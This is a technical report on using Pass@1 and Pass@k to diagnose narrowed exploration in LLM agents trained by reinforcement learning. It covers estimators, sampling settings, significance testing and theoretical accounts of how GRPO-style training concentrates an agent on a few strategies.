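# Using Pass@k and Pass@1 to diagnose narrow exploration in LLM agents trained by reinforcement learning

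## What the two success rates say about an agent in training

Pass@1 is the probability that an AI agent completes a task in a single attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, where k might be 8, 64 or 256. Both are averaged over a set of tasks. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning compare the two numbers before and after training because they do not always move in the same direction. When Pass@1 rises and Pass@k falls, researchers usually suspect that the agent has settled on a few ways of solving tasks and has stopped trying others.

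### Agents, turns and trajectories

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts in a loop with an environment, such as a search engine, a code repository or a game. The model receives a task and writes an action, often after some written reasoning. The environment carries out the action and returns the result, and the model writes its next action using the task and everything written and returned so far. Each action and its result make up one turn. The loop ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches the turn limit, T. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) formalizes this loop and adds a verifier, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a software task, the verifier may run the project's tests on the agent's patch.

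A trajectory is one complete attempt, including every action and every reply. Its turns depend on one another. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the film, read the director's name in the result, and then search for the director. If the turn limit allows only one search, starting over a hundred times does not help unless the model already knows who the director is.

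The model acts as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next output given the trajectory so far. The software that runs the agent samples the next output from those probabilities, so two attempts at the same task usually differ. A slightly different first query can return different pages and lead to a different answer.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across the options. The formula is −Σ p log p, summed over all the options, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies it to the model's next token. Four options at 25% each give an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one option has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17, and the policy will choose the first option at that point in nearly every attempt.

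### One pass of reinforcement learning

Training starts from a base model, which is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. In each iteration, the training program picks a batch of tasks and runs the current policy several times on each. The verifier scores every trajectory, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs in the better trajectories more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The next iteration samples new trajectories from the updated policy.

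In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small agents on batches of 8 tasks, with 16 trajectories per task and at most five turns per trajectory, and repeated the cycle 100 to 200 times. When reward depends only on success, each update relies on a score for the whole attempt, which doesn't identify which search or move was right.

Methods differ in how they decide which trajectories count as better. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each trajectory with the others that the policy produced for the same task. It subtracts the group's mean score from the trajectory's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. In the agent version that Wang and colleagues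 describe, every token the model wrote in a trajectory gets that trajectory's weight, including the tokens of misguided steps in an attempt that eventually succeeded.

PPO, the older method, comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). When researchers apply it to language models, they usually use a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from a given point, and the update favours outputs that did better than the estimate. PPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a probability far in one step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the second network, which saves memory.

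In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns by reproducing example trajectories, perhaps written by people or generated by a stronger model, rather than by trial and error. Many teams do some SFT before reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped SFT when they trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

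### Eight attempts at one task

Say an agent tries to fix one software bug eight times, starting from scratch each time, and the tests pass on the third and sixth attempts. The estimate of Pass@1 for this bug is two in eight, or 25%. For Pass@8 the bug simply counts as solved, because at least one of the eight attempts worked. It would count as solved with one success and equally with eight. An evaluator repeats this over a few hundred tasks and averages. (The same log also yields Pass@2 or Pass@4, by a counting formula that the next section derives.)

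Pass@1 and Pass@8 therefore respond to different changes. If training takes the agent from two successes in eight to six, Pass@1 for this bug triples and Pass@8 doesn't change. If another bug goes from one success in eight to none, the Pass@1 average falls only slightly, while Pass@8 counts one fewer task as solved. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) calls Pass@1 a measure of reliability and Pass@k a measure of what the model can reach at all.

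### Why training needs variety

Exploration means trying different paths, while exploitation means repeating the path that already works. In the basic training pass, exploration comes only from the randomness of sampling. If the agent never samples a path, the verifier cannot score it, and the update has no success from that path to reinforce.

In GRPO, when every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the mean, so every weight is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a group gives the model nothing to learn from, apart from an optional penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, though such a task hardly needs more training. With success-or-failure rewards and groups of eight, Pass@8 on the training tasks is the expected share of tasks that supply at least one success to learn from. A fall in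 Pass@8 therefore matters for the training run itself, regardless of any benchmark.

Training should reduce variety to some extent, because an agent that has found a good way to do something should do it more often. Entropy falls as a result, which becomes a problem when it happens too early. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of entropy in agent training, summarizes earlier findings that higher entropy supports broader search and that a rapid drop can leave the policy overly deterministic. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in a simple gambling task, where the agent chooses between options with symbolic names. Early trajectories contained varied reasoning about what the names might mean, but later ones repeated a fixed template, and performance eventually collapsed too.

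Agents are more exposed to this than models that answer in one go, because choices multiply across turns. If a solution needs an unusual action at three separate turns, each with a probability of 10%, the agent finds it about once in 1,000 attempts. If training halves each probability to 5%, that becomes once in 8,000. *Long-MDR* (2026) makes the same point about long tasks: a modest drop in entropy at each action can mean a much larger drop in the variety of whole trajectories. One standard countermeasure, which Schulman and colleagues listed as an option for PPO, is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favours a more even spread of probability.

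### The puzzle

Given all this, one might expect Pass@k to fall in every run as the agent commits to what works. It doesn't. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained agents in several environments and got both patterns. In the grid games Sokoban and FrozenLake, Pass@8 fell during training while Pass@1 edged up. In ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, both numbers rose. (Their Pass@1 is the success rate of the single most probable trajectory, which is not quite the average over samples. They also report single runs.)

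In the rest of this report, "narrowing" means a fall in Pass@k while Pass@1 holds or rises. It can be slight. In one of Verma's own runs, Pass@64 fell by about three points while Pass@1 rose by about two.

Whether Pass@k rises or falls during training depends on some combination of the model, task and training procedure, not on the environment alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also trained an agent on FrozenLake, but with a newer, larger model and a different set-up, and its Pass@8 rose from 61.6% to 72.4%.

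### More reliable, or newly able?

The two patterns correspond to two interpretations of what reinforcement learning does to a model. Training may only make the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, which Zhai and colleagues call efficiency improvement, or it may add solutions that the base model did not have, which they call capability expansion. They stress that Pass@1 cannot distinguish the two. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that the agent solves twice as many tasks or that it solves the same tasks twice as often.

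Pass@k at large k is supposed to show whether training has made a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve or has added solutions. Given enough attempts, an unreliable model will eventually solve every task it is capable of solving, so the benefit of reliability should fade as k grows. If training has added solutions, the trained model should stay ahead. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found support for the reliability explanation in mathematics and code, where base models overtook their trained versions at large k. Zhai and colleagues found support for added solutions in agents that answer questions by searching, at least where one search depends on the result of another.

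Which reading is right affects how a lot of money should be spent. If training expands what agents can do, better training algorithms and better exploration are worth paying for. If it only makes agents more reliable, the base model limits what they can do, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that the effort should go into pretraining and data.

Both readings can be true of one run, though. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training on reasoning tasks. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others that the base model had solved. Pass@256 reflects only the net change, so it can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Zhai and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. Their agent solved 84 of 100 mathematics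 problems not used in training, both before and after training, but it had gained three problems and lost three others. With 64 attempts per problem, some of that change is probably luck.

The word "new" is also difficult to apply. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so "the base model cannot solve this" always means that it did not solve it within some number of attempts. When Zhu and colleagues checked a trained agent's actions against the base model, most of the individual actions looked fairly ordinary, but the successful trajectories as a whole were far more probable under the trained model. If the base model might take each step but would almost never take all of them in a row, whether to call the result a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a choice of words. An engineer can measure whether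 the agent solves more tasks at a k that the budget allows.

### Continue, stop or change the run

Comparing the two rates matters most to someone deciding whether to keep paying for a half-finished training run. A rising Pass@1 may not be enough reason to continue, because Pass@k on the training tasks could be falling at the same time. If it is, a growing number of tasks may be producing groups of attempts with no successes, which leaves less for the agent to learn from in further training.

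The *Long-MDR* team has a rule for this kind of decision. They diagnose a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward has stopped rising, because a policy that is learning well also becomes more certain. They then return to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the collapse and resume with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This discards every training step since the checkpoint, so a false alarm wastes useful training. Verma gives another reason not to act too soon. In his runs, the training score lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and ten steps without improvement meant almost nothing.

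The right decision also depends on how people will use the agent. For a product that shows each customer one answer, gaining two points of Pass@1 may well be worth losing three points of Pass@64. But the same change would leave more bugs unfixed for a team that runs its coding agent many times on each bug and keeps whichever patch passes the tests.

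## Computing Pass@1 and Pass@k from logged attempts

Both numbers come from the same log. For each task, the evaluator needs n, the number of independent attempts, and c, the number that succeeded. The estimate of Pass@1 is c/n. Pass@k is harder to estimate because the obvious formula gives answers that are too low.

### The counting formula

Eight attempts per task give an estimate of Pass@8 that is right on average but noisy, since each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, ran more attempts than they needed: 200 per problem, for values of k up to 100. They then calculated how often a random selection of k attempts from the log would include a success:

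Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Since n−c attempts failed, C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures, and the fraction is the share of selections that contain no success. If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 1.

If 3 of 16 attempts succeed and k is 8, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight attempts, and 1,287 of them include no successes. That fraction is 0.10, so the estimate of Pass@8 is 0.90. Multiplying 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 gives the same fraction, because it is the chance that all three successes are among the eight attempts left out. Software should multiply terms this way because the binomial coefficients become very large with 200 attempts.

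The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. If the agent's true success rate on the task is p, the true Pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. Any k attempts chosen without looking at their results all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such selections that contain only failures, so its expected value is also (1−p)^k. The selections overlap, but this doesn't affect the expected value of an average.

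Chen, Tworek and colleagues prove this by algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected fraction is a sum over every possible count i. In each term, C(n−i, k) × C(n, i) / C(n, k) simplifies to C(n−k, i). The sum then equals (1−p)^k, because the remaining factors form a complete set of binomial probabilities, which add up to 1.

A single log of n attempts is enough to compute Pass@k for every k up to n. For example, the software bug from the previous section, with two successes in eight attempts, has a Pass@2 of 46% and a Pass@4 of 79%.

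### Why the shortcut comes out too low

Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a Pass@8 of 0.81 instead of 0.90 for 3 successes in 16 attempts. This substitution is equivalent to drawing attempts from the log with replacement, so one failed attempt can appear several times in the same group of eight.

On average, the shortcut underestimates Pass@8, even though it gives the correct value of 0.81 in this example if the true success rate is exactly 3/16. The evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and c changes from one log to the next. The counting formula gives 0.77 for a log with two successes, 0.90 for three and 0.96 for four, and at a true rate of 3/16 it averages 0.81 over all possible logs. The shortcut averages only 0.73, because its estimate falls more when a log has fewer successes than expected than it rises when a log has more.

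Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the bias doesn't fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can look better just because it has more logged attempts. The bias also depends on the success rate, which training changes, so it may not cancel out when someone compares two checkpoints.

Another error, averaging success rates across tasks before computing Pass@k, can instead lead to an overestimate. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves a second. Its average success rate is 50%, which would give a Pass@8 of 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%, but its actual Pass@8 over the two tasks is 50%. Pass@k has to be computed for each task and then averaged.

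### Sampled Pass@1 and greedy success

The Pass@1 described so far is computed from sampled attempts. Some papers use the same name for success under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token.

Sampled Pass@1 can never exceed Pass@k, because the first attempt is one of the k. The greedy success rate can exceed Pass@k, however, because the greedy trajectory may not be among those sampled. For example, in a five-turn task where the correct action at each turn is a single token with 60% probability, the greedy agent always succeeds. A sampled attempt gets all five turns right only 7.8% of the time, and Pass@8 is 48%.

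Mixing the two measures can therefore produce narrowing on paper where there is none. Here is another invented five-turn task, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action, at each turn | 48% | 45% |
| Wrong actions, at each turn | 52% | 30% and 25% |
| Entropy at each turn | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| Greedy success | 0% | 100% |
| Sampled Pass@1 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Pass@8 | 19% | 14% |

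When a policy becomes more spread out and its sampled attempts become slightly worse, greedy success can still rise sharply while Pass@8 falls. An evaluator who compares these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the agent has narrowed.

The grid-game results in the previous section raise this question because Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe Pass@1 as the success rate of the highest-probability trajectory, but their appendix gives the evaluation settings as temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which means ordinary sampling from the full distribution. Their figures also look like averages over sampled attempts. Nearly all the Pass@8 results for Sokoban are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 test puzzles, and one greedy attempt at each of 256 puzzles could not produce their Pass@1 of 25.6%. So the gap they report is probably not an artefact of mixing greedy and sampled attempts, though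 they should have stated clearly how they measured Pass@1.

The gap between sampled and greedy scores depends on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. With their own minimal agent software, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, the greedy setting. Another coding model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0.

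Runs also differed at temperature 0. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs at this setting ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because rounding and request batching vary slightly in the software that runs the model. In one pair of temperature-0 runs by a third model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and broke the program's syntax, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

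### Success on every attempt

A customer whose refund goes wrong is not helped if another attempt would have worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. It is estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections of k attempts that contain only successes. For the log with 3 successes in 16 attempts, Pass@2 is 35% and pass^2 is 2.5%.

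In their tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% success rate, GPT-4o would have solved only about 2% in all eight. The agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. The table lists one of their results alongside two from Bjarnason and colleagues.

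| Agent | k | All k succeed | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 10.9% | 51.7% | 89.4% |

Reinforcement learning can greatly increase this kind of reliability. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a Microsoft article about the same benchmark, reports that after 50 training steps Qwen3.8-27B passed all 20 attempts on 107 of the 507 tasks, up from 38. (The starting figure is 7.5%, which doesn't match the 10.9% in the paper.) Exploration can narrow despite such a gain. For example, if training raises one task's success rate from 50% to 100% and lowers another's from 5% to zero, the all-20 rate over the pair rises from almost zero to 50%, while Pass@20 falls from 82% to 50%.

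### Settings to hold fixed

Chen, Zhu and colleagues call Pass@k an indirect proxy for exploration because correlated attempts or a different sampling temperature can also change it. An evaluator comparing checkpoints has to keep those other influences constant.

The number of attempts per task, n, must be at least k and preferably well above it. When n equals k, the counting formula returns only 0 or 1 for each task, which brings back the noise it was meant to remove. Zhai and colleagues drew 64 attempts and reported k up to 64, so their Pass@64 figures have this problem. The counting formula allows a fair comparison between models with different n, as long as k is the same. Counting the tasks each model solved at least once would favor the model with more attempts.

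**Temperature.** The model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the sampling software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. The best temperature depends on k. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for Pass@1 and 0.8 for Pass@100.

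The best temperature can also depend on the checkpoint, so one shared temperature isn't enough. Suppose training did nothing except double every raw score. The trained model at temperature 1.0 would then behave exactly like the base model at 0.5, and its Pass@k would probably be lower. Raising the temperature to 2.0 would restore the base model's behaviour at 1.0. An evaluator who compared the checkpoints at a single temperature would see a loss of solutions, but testing each checkpoint at several temperatures would show that the solutions can be recovered. The evaluator should choose the best temperature on one set of tasks and report results on another, since the highest of several noisy Pass@k estimates is partly luck.

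Zhai and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.7 and say that a temperature sweep is among the most important checks they didn't run. They worry that training may reduce entropy and so lower Pass@64. This would make their main finding look weaker than it is, because their trained search agent came out ahead at k = 64.

Top-p needs the same attention because it drops the least probable tokens at each step. A top-p of 0.9, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A solution that needs a dropped token will never appear, however large k is.

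**Turn limit.** Both checkpoints should have the same turn limit, and the log should record it, because extra attempts can't make up for too few turns. Zhai and colleagues use a measure called Pass@(k,T), which varies the turn limit as well as k, and they ran new attempts for each limit.

A seed is the number that starts a random generator. In a generated game such as Sokoban, one seed determines the puzzle, and it should be the same for every checkpoint so that they all face the same puzzles. The seed for sampling the model's tokens should differ between attempts, because otherwise the evaluator may log the same attempt 64 times.

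Randomness in the environment can raise Pass@k even when the agent doesn't explore. FrozenLake's ice is slippery, so the player sometimes slides in a direction the agent didn't choose. An agent that always takes the same route and slips into a hole half the time has a Pass@8 of 99.6% without ever trying a second route. In τ-bench, the randomness comes from a language model that simulates the customer. Zhai and colleagues avoided the problem by using a search tool that always returns the same paragraph for the same query. An evaluator can fix the environment's seed for each task to measure the agent's own variety, but should let the seed vary to predict performance in use.

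Each attempt must also start from a clean copy of the environment. Li and colleagues warn that Pass@k becomes unreliable if two attempts share database rows, cached tool results or side effects. For example, if the first attempt issues a refund, the second is no longer an attempt at the same task.

### How much of a difference is noise

Scores vary between runs even when every setting is fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 issues, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, at the typical level of variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

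More attempts don't make up for a small set of tasks. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 60 tasks with three attempts at each. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 7.3 points if all 180 attempts behave like independent draws. It is 12.7 points if the agent either always or never solves each task, because the repeat attempts then add no information. The actual margin lies between these two values, so an error bar that treats every attempt as a separate data point is usually too narrow.

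The standard way to compute a confidence interval for Pass@k is to resample tasks, a method known as the bootstrap. The evaluator draws tasks from the benchmark at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recomputes Pass@k. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each drawn task includes all its attempts, from both models if two are being compared. Since a hard task is usually hard for both, this pairing tends to narrow the interval for the difference. The intervals can still be wide. In one comparison in *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software tasks, a 31-point lead in Pass@3 had an interval from about 14 to 48 points, based on 20,000 resamples.

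*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, uses random sign flips to test whether a difference between two models' scores could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, the difference on any task could just as easily have gone the other way. The test randomly keeps or flips the sign of each task's difference, repeats this 20,000 times, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also adjusts for the number of comparisons, as a team testing a dozen checkpoints would need to do.

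When tasks are marked only as solved or unsolved, McNemar's exact test can compare two models without simulation. It ignores tasks that both models solved or that neither solved. If the models are equally good and had equal numbers of attempts, each remaining task is equally likely to have been solved by either one.

The test has little power when counts are small. Zhai and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions that require one search to build on another. Their agent trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model never solved, and the base model solved one that the trained agent never did. Six fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence that training added solutions. The agent's split against the model trained by supervised finetuning was nine to one, and chance would produce a split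 at least that uneven 2% of the time. If two models differ on five or fewer questions, the probability can't fall below the customary 5% threshold, even when the same model solved all of them.

A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equal. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark of 1,006 problems, notes this about two pairs of models that the test couldn't distinguish.

None of these methods accounts for variation between independent training runs. *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on training models with their own outputs, notes this limit in its own intervals, which describe only uncertainty about the tasks, given the runs that took place. An evaluator with one run can establish that two checkpoints differ, but researchers have to train several times to claim that a training method narrows agents' exploration in general.

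### Tasks with no successes

An agent that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 0.99^64, or 53%, chance of failing all of 64 attempts, and an 8% chance of failing all of 256. A log with no successes therefore doesn't prove that the agent can't solve the task. With 64 attempts, such a log is compatible with any success rate up to about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence.

This can make an unchanged model appear to learn. If a model has a true success rate of 1% on each of 100 tasks and gets 64 attempts at each, it will leave about 53 unsolved. Run again, the same model will solve about 25 of those 53. An evaluator who looked only at the tasks unsolved in the first run would report about 25 new abilities. Comparing all 100 tasks would also show about 25 that the model solved in the first run but not the second.

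The remedy is to use one set of base-model attempts to pick the tasks and a fresh set as the baseline. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) does this in a study of 18 trained versions of two small mathematics models. For one of the two models, Duan split the 256 base attempts per problem into 128 for choosing rarely solved problems and two sets of 64 as separate baselines. Duan estimated how consistently independent training runs improve the same problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates for the two models were 0.89 and 0.90 when all runs shared one baseline, but fell to 0.80 and 0.84 with separate baselines.

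## Why training can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@k

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its Pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p rises. Pass@1 and Pass@k therefore can't move in opposite directions on a single task. Their averages across tasks can do so only if training raises p on some tasks and lowers it on others. This is possible because the two averages weight those changes differently.

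### Rare successes and the gap

Suppose training raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Average Pass@1 rises by 19.5 points, but average Pass@64 falls by about 24, because the second task's Pass@64 drops from about 47% to zero while the first task's was already above 99.99%. At large k, Pass@k depends mostly on tasks the agent rarely solves.

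The gap between Pass@k and Pass@1 can shrink because the agent has improved. For a task the agent solves with probability p per attempt, the gap is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k, which is zero both when the agent always fails and when it always succeeds. For k = 8, the gap peaks at 65 points, when p is about 26%. If an agent improves from 26% to 99% on every task, its gap shrinks from 65 points to one while its Pass@1 and Pass@8 both rise.

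Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, proves that the gap between Pass@k and Pass@1 vanishes as a policy concentrates. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training this report describes. In Yu's model, a task has two correct routes. The agent has found one, and the other has a tiny probability ε. A batch of k attempts includes the second route with probability at most about kε, so the updates keep reinforcing the first, which Yu calls exploration collapse. But both Pass@1 and Pass@k rise towards 100% on that task, and the neglected route matters only if some other task needs it. The warning sign is therefore a fall in Pass@k rather than a smaller gap.

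### Two ways to fix a bug

Suppose a coding agent knows two strategies. With strategy A it edits the file where the error appears, and with strategy B it looks for the cause in the code that calls that file. A always fixes 80% of the bugs, B always fixes the other 20%, and neither ever fixes the other's bugs. The agent picks one strategy per attempt and can't tell which strategy a bug needs. It picks A 60% of the time before training and 99% of the time after.

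Pass@1 was 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 56.0%. It is now 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 79.4%. The same calculation for larger k uses 1 − (1 − p)^k for each kind of bug:

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The base model has a higher Pass@k than the trained agent once k passes a crossover point between 2 and 3. The trained agent can still use strategy B and would fix nearly every bug if given 256 attempts at each, but with eight attempts it leaves most of the bugs that need strategy B unfixed.

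### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO could produce this result without ever rewarding a wrong patch. At the start, the agent fails all eight attempts on a B bug only 1.7% of the time, so nearly every group of attempts on a B bug pushes it towards B. Each group on an A bug pushes it equally hard towards A, but there are four times as many of these groups. If both kinds of update change one shared preference, the agent shifts towards A. Once it picks A 99% of the time, 92% of the groups on B bugs contain no success, and the push towards B has almost disappeared.

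GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero when all the scores in a group are equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general rule for success-or-failure rewards. With s successes in a group of G, the push from failures towards successes is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, √(s(G − s))/G. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one, 0.5 with four and 0 with eight.

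A group of G attempts gives no learning signal if all of them succeed or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G when the success rate is p. For groups of eight, this probability exceeds one half once the success rate drops below about 8%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training. Agents have the same problem at the level of single turns. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) covers a method that samples several candidates for the next turn from the same point in a trajectory. If all the candidates score the same, the update is again zero.

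A group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal because the group's mean score is subtracted from each attempt's score. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) considers fixed weights of +1 for success and −1 for failure instead. With these weights, training on an all-failure group makes its attempts less probable and other attempts more probable. In expectation, a small step of this kind raises Pass@k on that task for every k.

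Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, bases an explanation of falling Pass@k on groups in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail in 92.3% of cases. At a 0.2% solve rate, they all fail in 98.4% of cases. These groups do no direct harm, but updates on other tasks change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer before training has reinforced it. Zhou therefore expected the losses to occur on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time.

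In three GRPO runs on mathematics with a 3,000-problem test set, the trained model lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved. Another table in the paper lists only about 200 lost problems across all difficulty levels, and the two figures can't both be right for the same set. The effect had the same direction in all three runs, but its size is unclear.

### Liu's price

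*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalizes the two-strategy example to any number of strategies and tasks. Each strategy has a fixed probability of solving each task. The policy gives each strategy a weight, which is the same for every task. The agent's success rate on a task is the weighted average of the strategies' success rates on it.

Liu writes f for a strategy's average success rate over all tasks. Under an idealized form of reinforcement learning, training for a time τ changes each strategy's weight w according to

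w(τ) ∝ w(0) · e^(τf)

after which the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. This is known as an exponential tilt. In the bug example, f is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the odds of picking A grow by a factor of e^(0.6τ). They start at 1.5 to 1 and reach 99 to 1 at τ ≈ 7. GRPO follows the tilt only approximately, and Liu supports that part with simulations rather than a proof.

The central theorem shows that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the tasks, every gain in Pass@1 makes the agent worse at some task. The strategies' weights always add up to 1, so any change in them takes weight from at least one strategy, and the agent gets worse at the tasks that only that strategy can solve.

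An update must worsen some tasks to improve others exactly when some set of positive task weights gives all strategies the same weighted total. With 80 A bugs and 20 B bugs, a weight of 1 for each A bug and 4 for each B bug does this, because strategy A scores 80 × 1 and strategy B scores 20 × 4. Every mixture of the two also scores 80. An update that improved results on some bugs and worsened none would raise that total, so no such update exists. Liu uses Stiemke's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to show the converse, that if no such weights exist, some update improves at least one task without worsening any other.

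It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. Liu gives this counterexample:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Task 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An agent that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the other 40% solves the three tasks 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, it solves them 96%, 96% and 100% of the time. Average success rises by 17 percentage points, and the success rate doesn't fall on any task.

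How much Pass@k falls for a given gain in Pass@1 depends on how far training goes. Liu requires every task's success rate to stay at or above a set fraction of its base rate, and finds the highest Pass@1 possible under that constraint. In the bug example, a fraction of one half lets the agent pick A 80% of the time, which gives a Pass@1 of 68.0% and a Pass@8 of 96.6%. Training to that point raises Pass@1 by 12 points and lowers Pass@8 by three, but raising Pass@1 by another 11 points lowers Pass@8 by 15 more.

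### When a loss becomes a crossover

Training can lower a model's success on a task without causing a crossover. Liu's extra condition, "fine coverage", is that only strategies with below-average success can solve the tasks that the base model solves least often. Training reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the lowest success rate on any task falls. When k is large enough, the hardest tasks determine which model has the higher Pass@k, so the base model must score higher. The bug example meets this condition because the base model solves B bugs least often (40%) and strategy B's average success of 0.2 is below the base model's 0.56.

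The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the base model had picked A only 30% of the time. A bugs would then be the hardest, and A would be the strategy with above-average success, so fine coverage would fail. Training that raises A to 60% lifts Pass@1 from 38% to 56% and Pass@8 from 95.4% to 99.6%, even though the agent gets worse at fixing B bugs. If the same run continues with the same update rule until A reaches 99%, the agent narrows and Pass@8 drops to 81.5%, well below its starting value.

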